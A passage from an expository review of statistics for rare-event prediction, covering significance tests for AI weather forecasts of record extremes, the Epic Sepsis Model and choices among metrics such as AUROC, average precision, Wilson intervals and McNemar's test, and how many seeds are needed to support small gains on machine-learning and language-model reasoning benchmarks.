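Here γ₀ is the variance of the daily differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k days apart. If the days were independent, V would equal γ₀ and the formula would give the ordinary standard error. L is the number of days over which dependence is allowed for. Wessel and colleagues set it to the lead time plus three days, which is six days for a three-day forecast. Suppose the differences have a correlation of 0.6 from one day to the next, 0.36 over two days, and so on. V is then about three times γ₀, and the standard error is about 1.7 times the ordinary one. A test statistic of 3.0 calculated as if the days were independent would fall to about 1.7, below the usual cut-off of 1.96.

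The test found a significant difference from the ECMWF ensemble in all 420 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time, after a correction for the number of tests.

The second method, the moving-block bootstrap, gives a confidence interval for the skill:

1. Draw a block of five consecutive days at random, with all their grid cells, and repeat until the sample is as long as the original year.
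2. Calculate both models' average scores on the drawn days, and the skill from those two averages.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

The bootstrap drew five-day blocks to keep most heatwaves intact, since drawing single days would break them up. Blocks of one or ten days led to the same conclusions. WeatherNext 2's Brier skill on heat records was 24%, with a bootstrap interval of 23 to 26%.

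This interval accounts for variation between the weeks of 2022, but not for variation between years or for errors in the ECMWF analyses used as the truth. Using weather stations as the truth instead changed the estimate by far more than the width of the interval. *Beyond the record* reports no significance tests and calls its comparisons descriptive.

### What the April result still supports

Taken at face value, the forecasts of deterministic AI models are too moderate on records and exceed the old record too rarely. This was the April study's central observation, and Biegert and colleagues found the same in another year and with Aurora added. Anyone who issues a warning only when one of these models predicts a record-breaking value will miss most records, including about 70 to 80% of heat records on land and over 90% of wind records.

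Its explanation, that the models cannot extrapolate, has much less support. Even an ideal conditional-mean forecast has errors that grow with the record margin, so such errors do not show that a model cannot extrapolate. The ensemble studies also found no general loss of skill beyond the old temperature records, although they tested different models and cannot show how GraphCast or FuXi would perform with better training. For heat and cold, but not for wind, even the claim that HRES has smaller errors on records depends on which dataset is used as the truth. The AI ensembles are also least consistent for wind.

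Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES did well on records because a single simulation does not shrink toward the mean as an AI forecast does. That is probably only part of the reason, since the simulator in the ten-day example did not shrink either and still did worse than the mean. HRES also predicted roughly the right number of cold and wind records in 2022, so frequent alarms cannot explain its high recall there. Some of the extremes it predicted must have been real ones that the AI models missed. It may have had better information about them, especially a day or two ahead, or it may have benefited from being scored against analyses from the same ECMWF system.

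## Clinical risk scores: how many events a metric needs

A hospital that screens patients with a learned risk score has to balance misses against false alarms, as a weather service does, but it usually has far fewer events to test on. The weather studies counted tens of thousands of record-breaking events in a year, while a medical test set may contain a few dozen suicide attempts or cardiac arrests. With so few events, the measured recall is unreliable whatever the event rate. This is a separate problem from a low event rate, which makes most alarms false even in a large study.

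### Why most alarms are false

Precision depends on the event rate p, the recall R and the false positive rate F, which is the share of non-events that the model wrongly flags:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) gives this formula for rare events such as cardiac arrest in hospital. Suppose one patient in a thousand has the event, and a model has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 who have the event and 999 of the 99,900 who don't. Its precision is 90/1,089, or about 8%. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, it would need a false positive rate of 0.09%.

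Few clinical predictors are that strong. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* expresses the requirement as a relative risk, the risk of flagged patients divided by that of unflagged ones:

relative risk = (precision − pR) / (p(1 − R))

At an event rate of 1% and a recall of 50%, a precision of 50% requires flagged patients to have 99 times the risk of unflagged patients. Even a precision of 10%, which is more than most suicide risk models achieve, requires 19 times the risk.

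A model with low precision can still be useful if the response is cheap. Bulgakov and Turchin give the saving from acting on every alarm as R(e − k/precision), expressed as a share of what the events would otherwise cost. Here e is the chance that the response prevents the event, and k is the cost of one response divided by the cost of one event. If the response works half the time, the model above saves money as long as k is below about 4%. A phone call might meet that condition where a day in intensive care would not. The formula leaves out the effect on staff, who may start to ignore a system with eleven false alarms for every real case.

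### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Studies of clinical risk scores usually report the AUROC first. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the alarm threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it does not depend on the threshold or the event rate.

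In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the alarm threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, for a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. Only 183 of the flagged patients, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

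Epic had reported better results. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it reduces false positives. A higher threshold would also have reduced the recall below 33% and left the AUROC unchanged.

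Epic released a second version in 2022, built from boosted trees that each hospital system can tune on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, and more than 100 still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits and followed the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The table shows the new version's results with the threshold at each site set to give 60% recall.

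| Site | AUROC | Event rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC and a third of Oregon's false positive rate, but its alarms are less likely to be right because sepsis is less common there. Its precision would be about 51% if it had Oregon's event rate and kept the same recall and false positive rate.

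The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues' recall figures exclude patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the recall there from 60% to about 42%.

The results also depend on whether the evaluator counts patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospitalisations both ways, using the untuned second version. At the patient level, they used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay, and found an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. At the prediction level, they checked every hour whether the recent scores predicted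 sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the precision to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level figures are too optimistic, partly because evaluators can choose the eight-hour window only once they know when sepsis began. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave within hours, so there is little time for false alarms. In the larger study, Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in AUROC, to between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, but staff would still have had to assess 24 to 69 alarms for each case.

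The original version used antibiotic orders as an input, and in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspected that its data reflected which patients clinicians thought might have sepsis. This criticism applies less to the new version. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Their study did not test whether the alarms save lives.

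### AUROC or average precision

The main alternative to AUROC is average precision, the usual estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve. To calculate it, the evaluator goes down the list from the highest score, notes the precision each time an event appears, and averages these values over all m events:

average precision = (1/m) Σ (k / rank of the k-th event)

A random ranking has an average precision close to the event rate.

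An invented example with 10 events among 1,000 patients shows how the two can disagree. Model G ranks five events first, then 495 non-events, then the other five events. Model H ranks 99 non-events first, then all 10 events.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average precision | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Events in the top 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Events in the top 109 | 5 | 10 |

A clinic with five appointments should use Model G, and a screening programme that can test 109 people should use Model H.

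Supporters of average precision argue that AUROC gives too much credit for ranking easy non-events correctly. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) makes this case for forecasts of war. *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric* (Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich, 2019) makes it for maps of where species live, because researchers can add any number of places far outside a species' range. Adding 9,000 healthy people who score below all 1,000 patients raises the AUROC to 0.98 for Model G and 0.99 for Model H. It does not change average precision or the number of false alarms at any threshold that catches an event.

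McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that rarity is the wrong reason to choose between the metrics. They show that both depend on the false positive rate at the score t of a randomly chosen event:

AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

average precision = 1 − (1 − p) × E[F(t) / share of patients flagged at t]

Average precision gives more weight to false positives near the top of the list because it divides by the share of patients flagged. Suppose a list has 10 events and 990 non-events, and a developer corrects one mistake by swapping an event with the non-event just above it. Any such swap raises the AUROC by 0.0001. Moving the first event from second place to first raises the average precision by 0.05, but moving the last event from 500th place to 499th raises it by only 0.000004.

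This extra weight at the top can also harm groups in which the event is less common, because their events tend to score lower. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose the best of several random changes to the ranking. Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by average precision made it worse in the 1% group. Their results on real data were mixed where the groups had similar event rates.

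They recommend average precision when false positives have serious consequences and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for expensive experiments. They recommend AUROC when misses have serious consequences, when scarce help must be shared fairly among several groups, or when nobody knows how the model will be used. They also found 424 papers that claim average precision is better for rare events in general, 167 of them without a citation.

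Their argument that the choice of metric depends on use rather than rarity is convincing. Their advice for when misses are especially harmful is less convincing, because AUROC also averages over thresholds that would flag half of all patients, and few hospitals could act on that many flags. Reporting both metrics takes little effort, but a hospital also needs the precision and recall at the threshold it will use.

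Another drawback of average precision is that its values are not comparable between event rates. *Predicting the uptake of long-term care allowance in Austria* reports models for periods of one month to one year. As the event rate rose from 0.7% to 8.5%, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.09 to 0.28, while the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75. Random scores would give a precision–recall area about equal to the event rate, so 0.09 is about 12 times the random level and 0.28 only about 3 times.

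### A metric without the event rate

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, proposes metrics that stay stable as events become rarer. The main one is

M = R / (αF + 1 − α)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily false positives count. In his simulations, the threshold with the best F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as the event rate fell from 1% to one in a million, so that the model would almost never raise an alarm. The thresholds with the best M stayed well inside the range.

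Whether that stability is useful depends on how much harm a missed event does. Suppose one threshold gives a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01, and a lower one gives 0.95 and 0.05. With α at 0.5, M is 1.78 for the first and 1.81 for the second, so the second scores higher at every event rate. At an event rate of 1%, switching to it adds about 79 false alarms for each extra event caught. At one in a million, it adds about 800,000. This choice assumes, as Nikolopoulos states, that a missed event becomes more harmful in proportion to its rarity. He gives bank supervision as an example, but it is hard to see why a case of sepsis should matter more in a hospital with fewer cases.

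He also reports that AUROC rises toward 1 as events become rarer and so stops distinguishing between models. Rarity alone cannot cause this, because AUROC is the probability that an event scores higher than a non-event, which does not depend on the event rate if the score distributions of the two groups stay the same. The rise probably comes from something else in the simulation, which had as few as 20 events at the lowest rate.

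### The simulation by Minus and colleagues

Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, separated the effect of the event rate from that of the number of events. They started with records of 3,081,420 mental health visits, one per patient, with 149 predictors. A suicide attempt followed 0.92% of the visits. The simulation then had four steps:

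1. Draw between 5,000 and 1,000,000 visits with their real predictors, and generate outcomes from a model fitted to the real data, at an event rate of 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84%.
2. Train a logistic regression, a ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting) or a random forest.
3. Estimate its performance by ten-fold cross-validation, and compare the estimate with the true performance on 1.6 million new simulated visits.
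4. Repeat this 2,500 times for each combination.

The reliability of the AUROC and recall estimates depended on the number of events in the training sample. When the top 10% of visits were flagged, the 95% interval for the random forest's recall was 0.32 wide with 46 events, whether those events came from 10,000 visits at the lowest rate or 5,000 at the middle one. With about 920 events, it was 0.06 wide. At around 1,000 events, the AUROC estimates had almost no bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The reliability of the specificity estimates (one minus the false positive rate) depended instead on the number of non-events.

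Precision, accuracy, F1 and the Brier score also depended on the event rate. At a given sample size, their estimates tended to be worse when events were rarer, although the bias disappeared as the number of events grew. The true value of precision changes with the event rate too, as the results for ridge regression trained on a million visits show:

| Event rate | AUROC | Recall, top 5% flagged | Precision, top 5% flagged |
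|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 4.8% |
| 0.92% | 0.84 | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| 1.84% | 0.83 | 0.44 | 15.0% |

A minimum of 1,000 events does not apply universally. Minus and colleagues did not vary how strongly the predictors relate to the outcome, and the type of model strongly affected performance in small samples. With 46 events and 149 predictors, logistic regression had a true AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.81 for ridge regression. Even with many events, researchers still have to decide what to measure. Tuttle and colleagues had 1,049 cases of sepsis and obtained AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.62 from the same hospitalisations.

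### The Wilson interval for recall

Many studies will never have 1,000 events, so they need an interval that works with ten. If a model catches 8 of 10 events, its measured recall R is 0.8. The usual normal approximation for m events is

R ± z √(R(1 − R)/m)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 0.55 to 1.05, although recall cannot exceed 1. For a model that catches all ten, it gives an interval of zero width.

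The approximation fails because it calculates the standard error from the measured recall, which may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true recall that lies within z standard errors of the measured value, with the standard error calculated from that possible recall. Solving for the two ends gives

[R + z²/(2m) ± z √(R(1 − R)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m)

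| Events caught | Normal approximation | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.82 |

*Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* reports a model of suicidal behaviour among 7,560 patients with multiple sclerosis, 52 of whom had the event. At a false positive rate of 10%, the model identified 19 of the 52, a recall of 37% with a Wilson interval of 25 to 50%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified one, a recall of 2% with a Wilson interval of 0.3 to 10%, whereas the normal approximation would give a lower limit below zero.

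The same formula works for precision if m is the number of flagged patients. Both uses assume that cases are independent, so a sepsis study should count each patient once rather than count every 15-minute score.

### McNemar's test on the events

Comparing two models on the same patients calls for a paired test. Suppose Model A detects 30 of 40 events and Model B detects 24. The strength of the evidence for a difference between them depends on how many events both models detect, which these totals do not show.

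| | Model A catches everything B does | Each catches some that the other misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 24 | 18 |
| Only A catches | 6 | 12 |
| Only B catches | 0 | 6 |
| Neither catches | 10 | 4 |
| McNemar's exact test | p = 0.03 | p = 0.24 |
| Unpaired test | p = 0.15 | p = 0.15 |

McNemar's test uses only the events that one model catches and the other misses. If the models have the same true recall, each of these events is equally likely to favour either model, like a coin toss. With b events caught only by A, c caught only by B, and n = b + c, the exact two-sided p-value is

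p = 2 × Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, for k = 0 to the smaller of b and c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from n. (If the result exceeds 1, p is 1.) In the first case, all six coin tosses favour A, so p = 2/64, or 0.03. In the second, 12 of 18 favour A, which happens easily by chance. The chi-square approximation that Williams gives, (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), leads to p-values of 0.04 and 0.24.

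The unpaired test compares 30/40 with 24/40 as if the events came from different patients, so it gives the same result in both cases. In the second case, both models catch 18 of the events, the number expected if their catches were independent. Pairing therefore removes no noise, and the exact p-value is higher than 0.15 mainly because exact tests are conservative with small counts.

The exact test can give a p-value below 0.05 only if the models disagree on at least six events, since five disagreements that all favor the same model give 0.06. A study with ten events will rarely have six disagreements unless the models are very different.

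Running the test on all patients would compare the models' total errors, including false alarms. Suppose that, in the first case, A also raises 100 false alarms that B avoids, and B raises 80 that A avoids. B also misses six events that A catches, so it makes 86 errors that A does not. A looks slightly worse, with 100, even though it catches more events. Testing the events alone avoids this, but a model can catch more events by flagging more patients. The comparison is fair only if both models flag the same number of patients, or if the researchers report a second test on the non-events.

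Williams generally prefers Bayesian analyses to significance tests, but he describes two ways to compare AUROCs. The DeLong test compares two AUROCs measured on the same patients, and a bootstrap can be used for both AUROC and average precision. Like McNemar's test, both procedures compare two fitted models, not the methods that produced them.

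## Small gains on image, text and reasoning benchmarks: how many seeds

McNemar's test can show that one fitted model catches more events than another, but researchers have to retrain both models with different seeds to find out whether the result would reverse. Repeating the training matters most on machine-learning benchmarks, where papers often present a gain of one or two percentage points as progress, although retraining can change a score by that much or more.

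### What a seed changes

Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained nine kinds of text classifier with 100 seeds each. Logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes scored the same every time, because their training is deterministic once the data are fixed. In a neural network, the seed determines the initial weights, the data order, and which parts of the network are switched off at each step by dropout, a technique against overfitting. On a sentiment dataset, the neural network XLNet had a mean F1 of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.21 across seeds. Yuan and Zobel note that papers have treated differences below 0.02 as evidence of improvement.

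Language models that write out answers add another source of chance. The model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A sampling seed fixes these draws, so the same trained model can solve a problem with one seed and fail with another. Scoring a model again takes much less compute than retraining it, and many papers vary only the sampling seed. This shows how precise the score is for one trained model, but not whether the training method would work as well a second time.

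### From three runs to an interval

*MLToolBench* (2026) reports success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% for a tool-using language model trained with three seeds. The standard deviation is 1.0 point, so the standard error of the mean is 1.0/√3, or 0.58 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 45.4% to 50.4%.

The interval is the mean ± t × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation over n seeds. The multiplier t replaces the usual 1.96 because a few runs give only a rough estimate of s. The paper reports "47.9 ± 1.0", where 1.0 is the standard deviation. The interval is 2.5 times as wide as that range.

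| Seeds per method | Multiplier | Half-width of the interval for one mean | Gap needed between two methods, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s | 2.27 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 s | 1.46 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 s | 0.94 s |

The last column gives the gap between two methods at which an unpaired t-test reaches p = 0.05, if both have standard deviation s across seeds. With three seeds per method, the gap has to be more than 2s to reach that threshold.

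The interval assumes roughly normal scores and covers only the variation that comes from changing the seed. The MLToolBench runs all started from the same partly trained model and used the same 80 training tasks, so their interval leaves out variation from the earlier training and the choice of tasks. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, initial weights and the choice of training settings all markedly affect results.

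To cover the test sample as well as the seed, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add up the variance from both for a comparison of two medical imaging models trained once each:

SE² = SE²(test cases) + δ²(model A) + δ²(model B)

Here δ is the standard deviation across seeds. A larger test set shrinks only the first term. In their simulations with δ at one percentage point, a claim of superiority was reasonably safe only when the difference exceeded 3 points, and a difference of about 1 point was unconvincing however large the test set.

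### Six matched runs

Suppose a team trains a baseline and a new model six times each, using the same seed and data split for both in each run, and measures tail recall.

| Run | Baseline | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Mean | 0.580 | 0.615 | 0.035 |

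An unpaired t-test divides the gain of 0.035 by a standard error of 0.061, which gives t = 0.6 and a p-value of about 0.58. A paired t-test divides the same gain by the standard error of the paired differences, 0.0076, which gives t = 4.6, a p-value of about 0.006 and a 95% interval of 0.015 to 0.055.

The paired t-test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and six values are too few to confirm this. The sign-flip test makes a weaker assumption, that if the new model is no better, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign.

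1. Calculate the mean difference, 0.035.
2. Give the six differences every possible combination of plus and minus signs, 2⁶ = 64 in all, and calculate the mean for each.
3. The p-value is the share of these means at least as far from zero as the real one. Only all plus and all minus qualify, so p = 2/64 = 0.031.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test works in the same way but replaces the differences with their ranks.

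1. Drop any zero differences and rank the rest by size, ignoring their signs. Here 0.01 gets rank 1 and 0.06 gets rank 6.
2. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and those of the negative ones. The sums are 21 and 0.
3. The p-value is the share of the 64 sign combinations whose smaller sum is no larger than the observed one. This is again 2/64, or 0.031.

Using ranks limits the effect of a run that goes badly wrong. If the baseline had collapsed to 0.12 in run 6, the difference there would be 0.60. The evidence for the new model would be no weaker, but the paired t would fall from 4.6 to 1.3, because one large difference inflates the standard deviation. The signed-rank and sign-flip p-values would both stay at 0.031, because all six differences would still be positive.

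Kassinos (*Kourkoutas-β*, 2025) reports both kinds of test for a new way of training neural networks. On a task with a rare trigger, the new method had a lower loss than a standard one on eight of ten matched seeds. The paired t-test gave p = 0.0022 and the signed-rank test gave p = 0.0098. The signed-rank value is 10 of the 1,024 possible sign combinations for ten seeds, which implies that the two seeds where the new method did worse had the two smallest differences in loss.

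A bootstrap interval does not assume a normal distribution. Resampling the six differences with replacement and keeping the middle 95% of the resulting means gives 0.022 to 0.048. This interval is about a third narrower than the t-interval because the ordinary bootstrap does not correct for the small number of runs.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts which percentiles to keep. Instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th, it takes the percentiles

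Φ(z₀ + (z₀ ± 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ ± 1.96)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correction z₀ is zero if half the bootstrap means lie below the observed mean, and a measures skewness by leaving out one difference at a time. The six differences are symmetric, so BCa changes almost nothing here.

Neither version of the bootstrap can give an interval that extends beyond the smallest and largest observed differences. With three seeds, one resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of the smallest difference drawn three times. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end, so the ordinary interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest. If differences are equally likely to fall on either side of the true gain, all three will fall on the same side one time in four, so this nominal 95% interval contains the true gain only 75% of the time.

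### When matching seeds helps

Pairing made a large difference in the example because the baseline and the new model rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.99, as real runs do only if they share something such as the data split. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general relation for n seeds:

variance of paired estimate = variance of unpaired estimate − (2/n) × covariance of the two scores

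If both methods have the same standard deviation and their scores have correlation ρ, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ).

Sharma trained tax policies in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income, on 22 shared seeds. The correlations between the matched results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the estimated change in wealth inequality had a paired interval of −0.052 to −0.027 and an unpaired interval of −0.097 to 0.018. The two policies differed only in the basic income, so a given seed probably led both toward similar solutions.

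Very different models may share much less. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained a network with memory and a smaller one without it on the same 30 seeds, for a task where an agent must find a ball on a grid. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points across seeds. If these rates were uncorrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of √(8.7² + 8.2²), or 12.0 points, and the published interval for the gap implies almost exactly that. Sharing a seed gave both networks the same order of training maps, but their results were not noticeably correlated.

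Sharma describes pairing as having no drawback when the correlation is zero, which is true of the variance. With few seeds, pairing still has a drawback because it raises the multiplier, from 2.78 to 4.30 for three runs each. The differences are also not independent, as the test assumes, when runs use overlapping training data, as in cross-validation.

### Why three seeds can never pass

The smallest two-sided p-value that a sign-flip or signed-rank test can give is 2/2ⁿ, which it reaches when all n differences have the same sign:

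| Matched pairs | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

This limit explains much of Du's (2025) result in *When +1% Is Not Enough*. Du tested small changes to training on three benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), CIFAR-10N (the same photographs with error-prone human labels) and AG News (headlines in four categories). The changes were label smoothing, which softens the target labels, alone or combined with random alterations of the images or deletion of words. Du declares a gain only if the BCa interval from matched seeds lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

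| Change | Gain in a single run | Mean gain over three pairs (BCa interval) | Unpaired p | Sign-flip p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 2.29 | 1.82 (0.37 to 2.62) | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing and altered images | 0.32 | 0.93 (0.32 to 1.47) | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing | 1.88 | 1.02 (−1.26 to 2.25) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10N, smoothing and altered images | 0.66 | 0.93 (0.35 to 1.41) | 0.09 | 0.24 |
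| AG News, smoothing | 0.46 | 0.64 (0.46 to 0.79) | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| AG News, smoothing and deleted words | 0.76 | 1.03 (0.76 to 1.20) | 0.003 | 0.24 |

All six single runs showed a gain, and the unpaired test was significant for both changes on AG News, but no gain passed the paired protocol. Du presents this as a guardrail against overclaiming. With three seeds, however, even a gain of 50 points would have failed, so the result was certain before the first run and is no evidence that the gains were noise. (The values of 0.24 come from drawing sign combinations at random; the exact figure is 0.25.)

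The drawback is that real gains go unrecognised. On AG News with deleted words, the published figures appear to imply differences of 0.76, 1.13 and 1.20 points. A paired t-test on these differences gives p = 0.02 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.62 points. The result is not conclusive, because the test assumes that the differences are normally distributed and there are only three of them. Still, the most reasonable response is to run more seeds rather than dismiss the change.

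Du suggests that the protocol can detect moderate gains from five seeds upward, but at a cut-off of 0.05 it needs at least six. With six, every seed has to favour the new method. If a method beats its baseline on 80% of seeds, all six pairs will favour it only 26% of the time.

Du also included two controls in which the "new" method was identical to the baseline. The method and baseline were trained with the same seed and had the same accuracy, so no test could have produced a false positive. Measuring the false-positive rate would require many comparisons between identical methods trained on different seeds.

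### Thirty questions and a small language model

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested small open models on mathematics benchmarks, including the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems a year, each worth 3.3 points. They scored nine trained models with 20 sampling seeds each and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot give a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In their main results, the standard deviations on AIME were at most 8.9 points. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is larger than many published gains.

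They recommend at least ten sampling seeds on such small tests. With ten seeds, a standard deviation of 5 points gives a standard error of 1.6. They then rescored published models under uniform conditions. The table shows some of the models made by further training R1-Distill 1.5B, a small DeepSeek model, with reinforcement learning that mostly rewards correct final answers. The intervals are unpaired t-intervals calculated from the published means and standard deviations over ten seeds.

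| Model | AIME 2024 score | Gain over R1-Distill | AIME 2025 score | Gain over R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 28.7 | | 22.3 | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 0.2 (−4.9 to 5.3) | 21.3 | −1.0 (−5.5 to 3.5) |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 3.3 (−1.8 to 8.4) | 24.0 | 1.7 (−2.7 to 6.1) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 6.0 (1.1 to 10.9) | 24.0 | 1.7 (−3.8 to 7.2) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 7.6 (3.3 to 11.9) | 27.0 | 4.7 (0.4 to 9.0) |
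| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 8.3 (2.8 to 13.8) | 30.3 | 8.0 (3.5 to 12.5) |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement for the Open-RS models, whose creators had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other tests. They conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks, and the intervals support this. They may be slightly too harsh on STILL-3, for which they found no significant gain, and on FastCuRL, for which they found no significant carry-over to AIME 2025, since both intervals exclude zero. STILL-3's scores overlap with the baseline's when compared by standard deviation, but comparing means requires standard errors. However, STILL-3's gain would not be significant after correcting for the nine models in this group, and it nearly vanished on the 2025 problems.

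Larger gains held up better. OpenThinker, a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on worked solutions, scored 30.5 on AIME 2024 and 26.0 on AIME 2025, while the standard instruction-tuned version scored 12.3 and 7.3. Reinforcement learning also helped when it started from models without instruction tuning. For example, Oat-Zero raised one such model's score from 51.7 to 73.5 on MATH500, a larger test than AIME.

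All these intervals cover only the variation from randomly sampling answers. They support the claim that the released DeepScaleR model beats the released R1-Distill model on these questions, but the study did not retrain either model. The same Open-RS model's score on AIME 2024 also differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds.

Several 2026 papers reduce sampling noise by averaging many answers to each question. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses 32 answers per question and reports standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME, close to the expected 0.85 (R1-Distill's 4.8 points divided by √32). It therefore treats differences of a point or less as noise. Noise is still a problem in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), where six evaluations of one model on AIME 2025 ranged from 20.4 to 23.3%.

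*TGRL* (2026) repeats its evaluations with five seeds and argues that its gains are reliable because they exceed the standard deviation of each method. With five seeds and an unpaired test, a gain has to be about 1.5 times the standard deviation to be statistically significant. The five runs also evaluate the same trained models, so they cannot show that the training method is reliable.

Papers that do retrain are more informative. *SD-Search* (2026) compares ways of training a model to answer questions with a search engine, using five training seeds for each. The new method scored 0.428 and a rival scored 0.404, both with a standard deviation of 0.008, and the new method scored higher on every seed. An unpaired t-test gives p below 0.002, while a two-sided signed-rank test with five pairs cannot give p below 0.0625. *SD-Search* describes the gap as consistent and does not claim statistical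 significance, which is fair given that the new method won on all five seeds.

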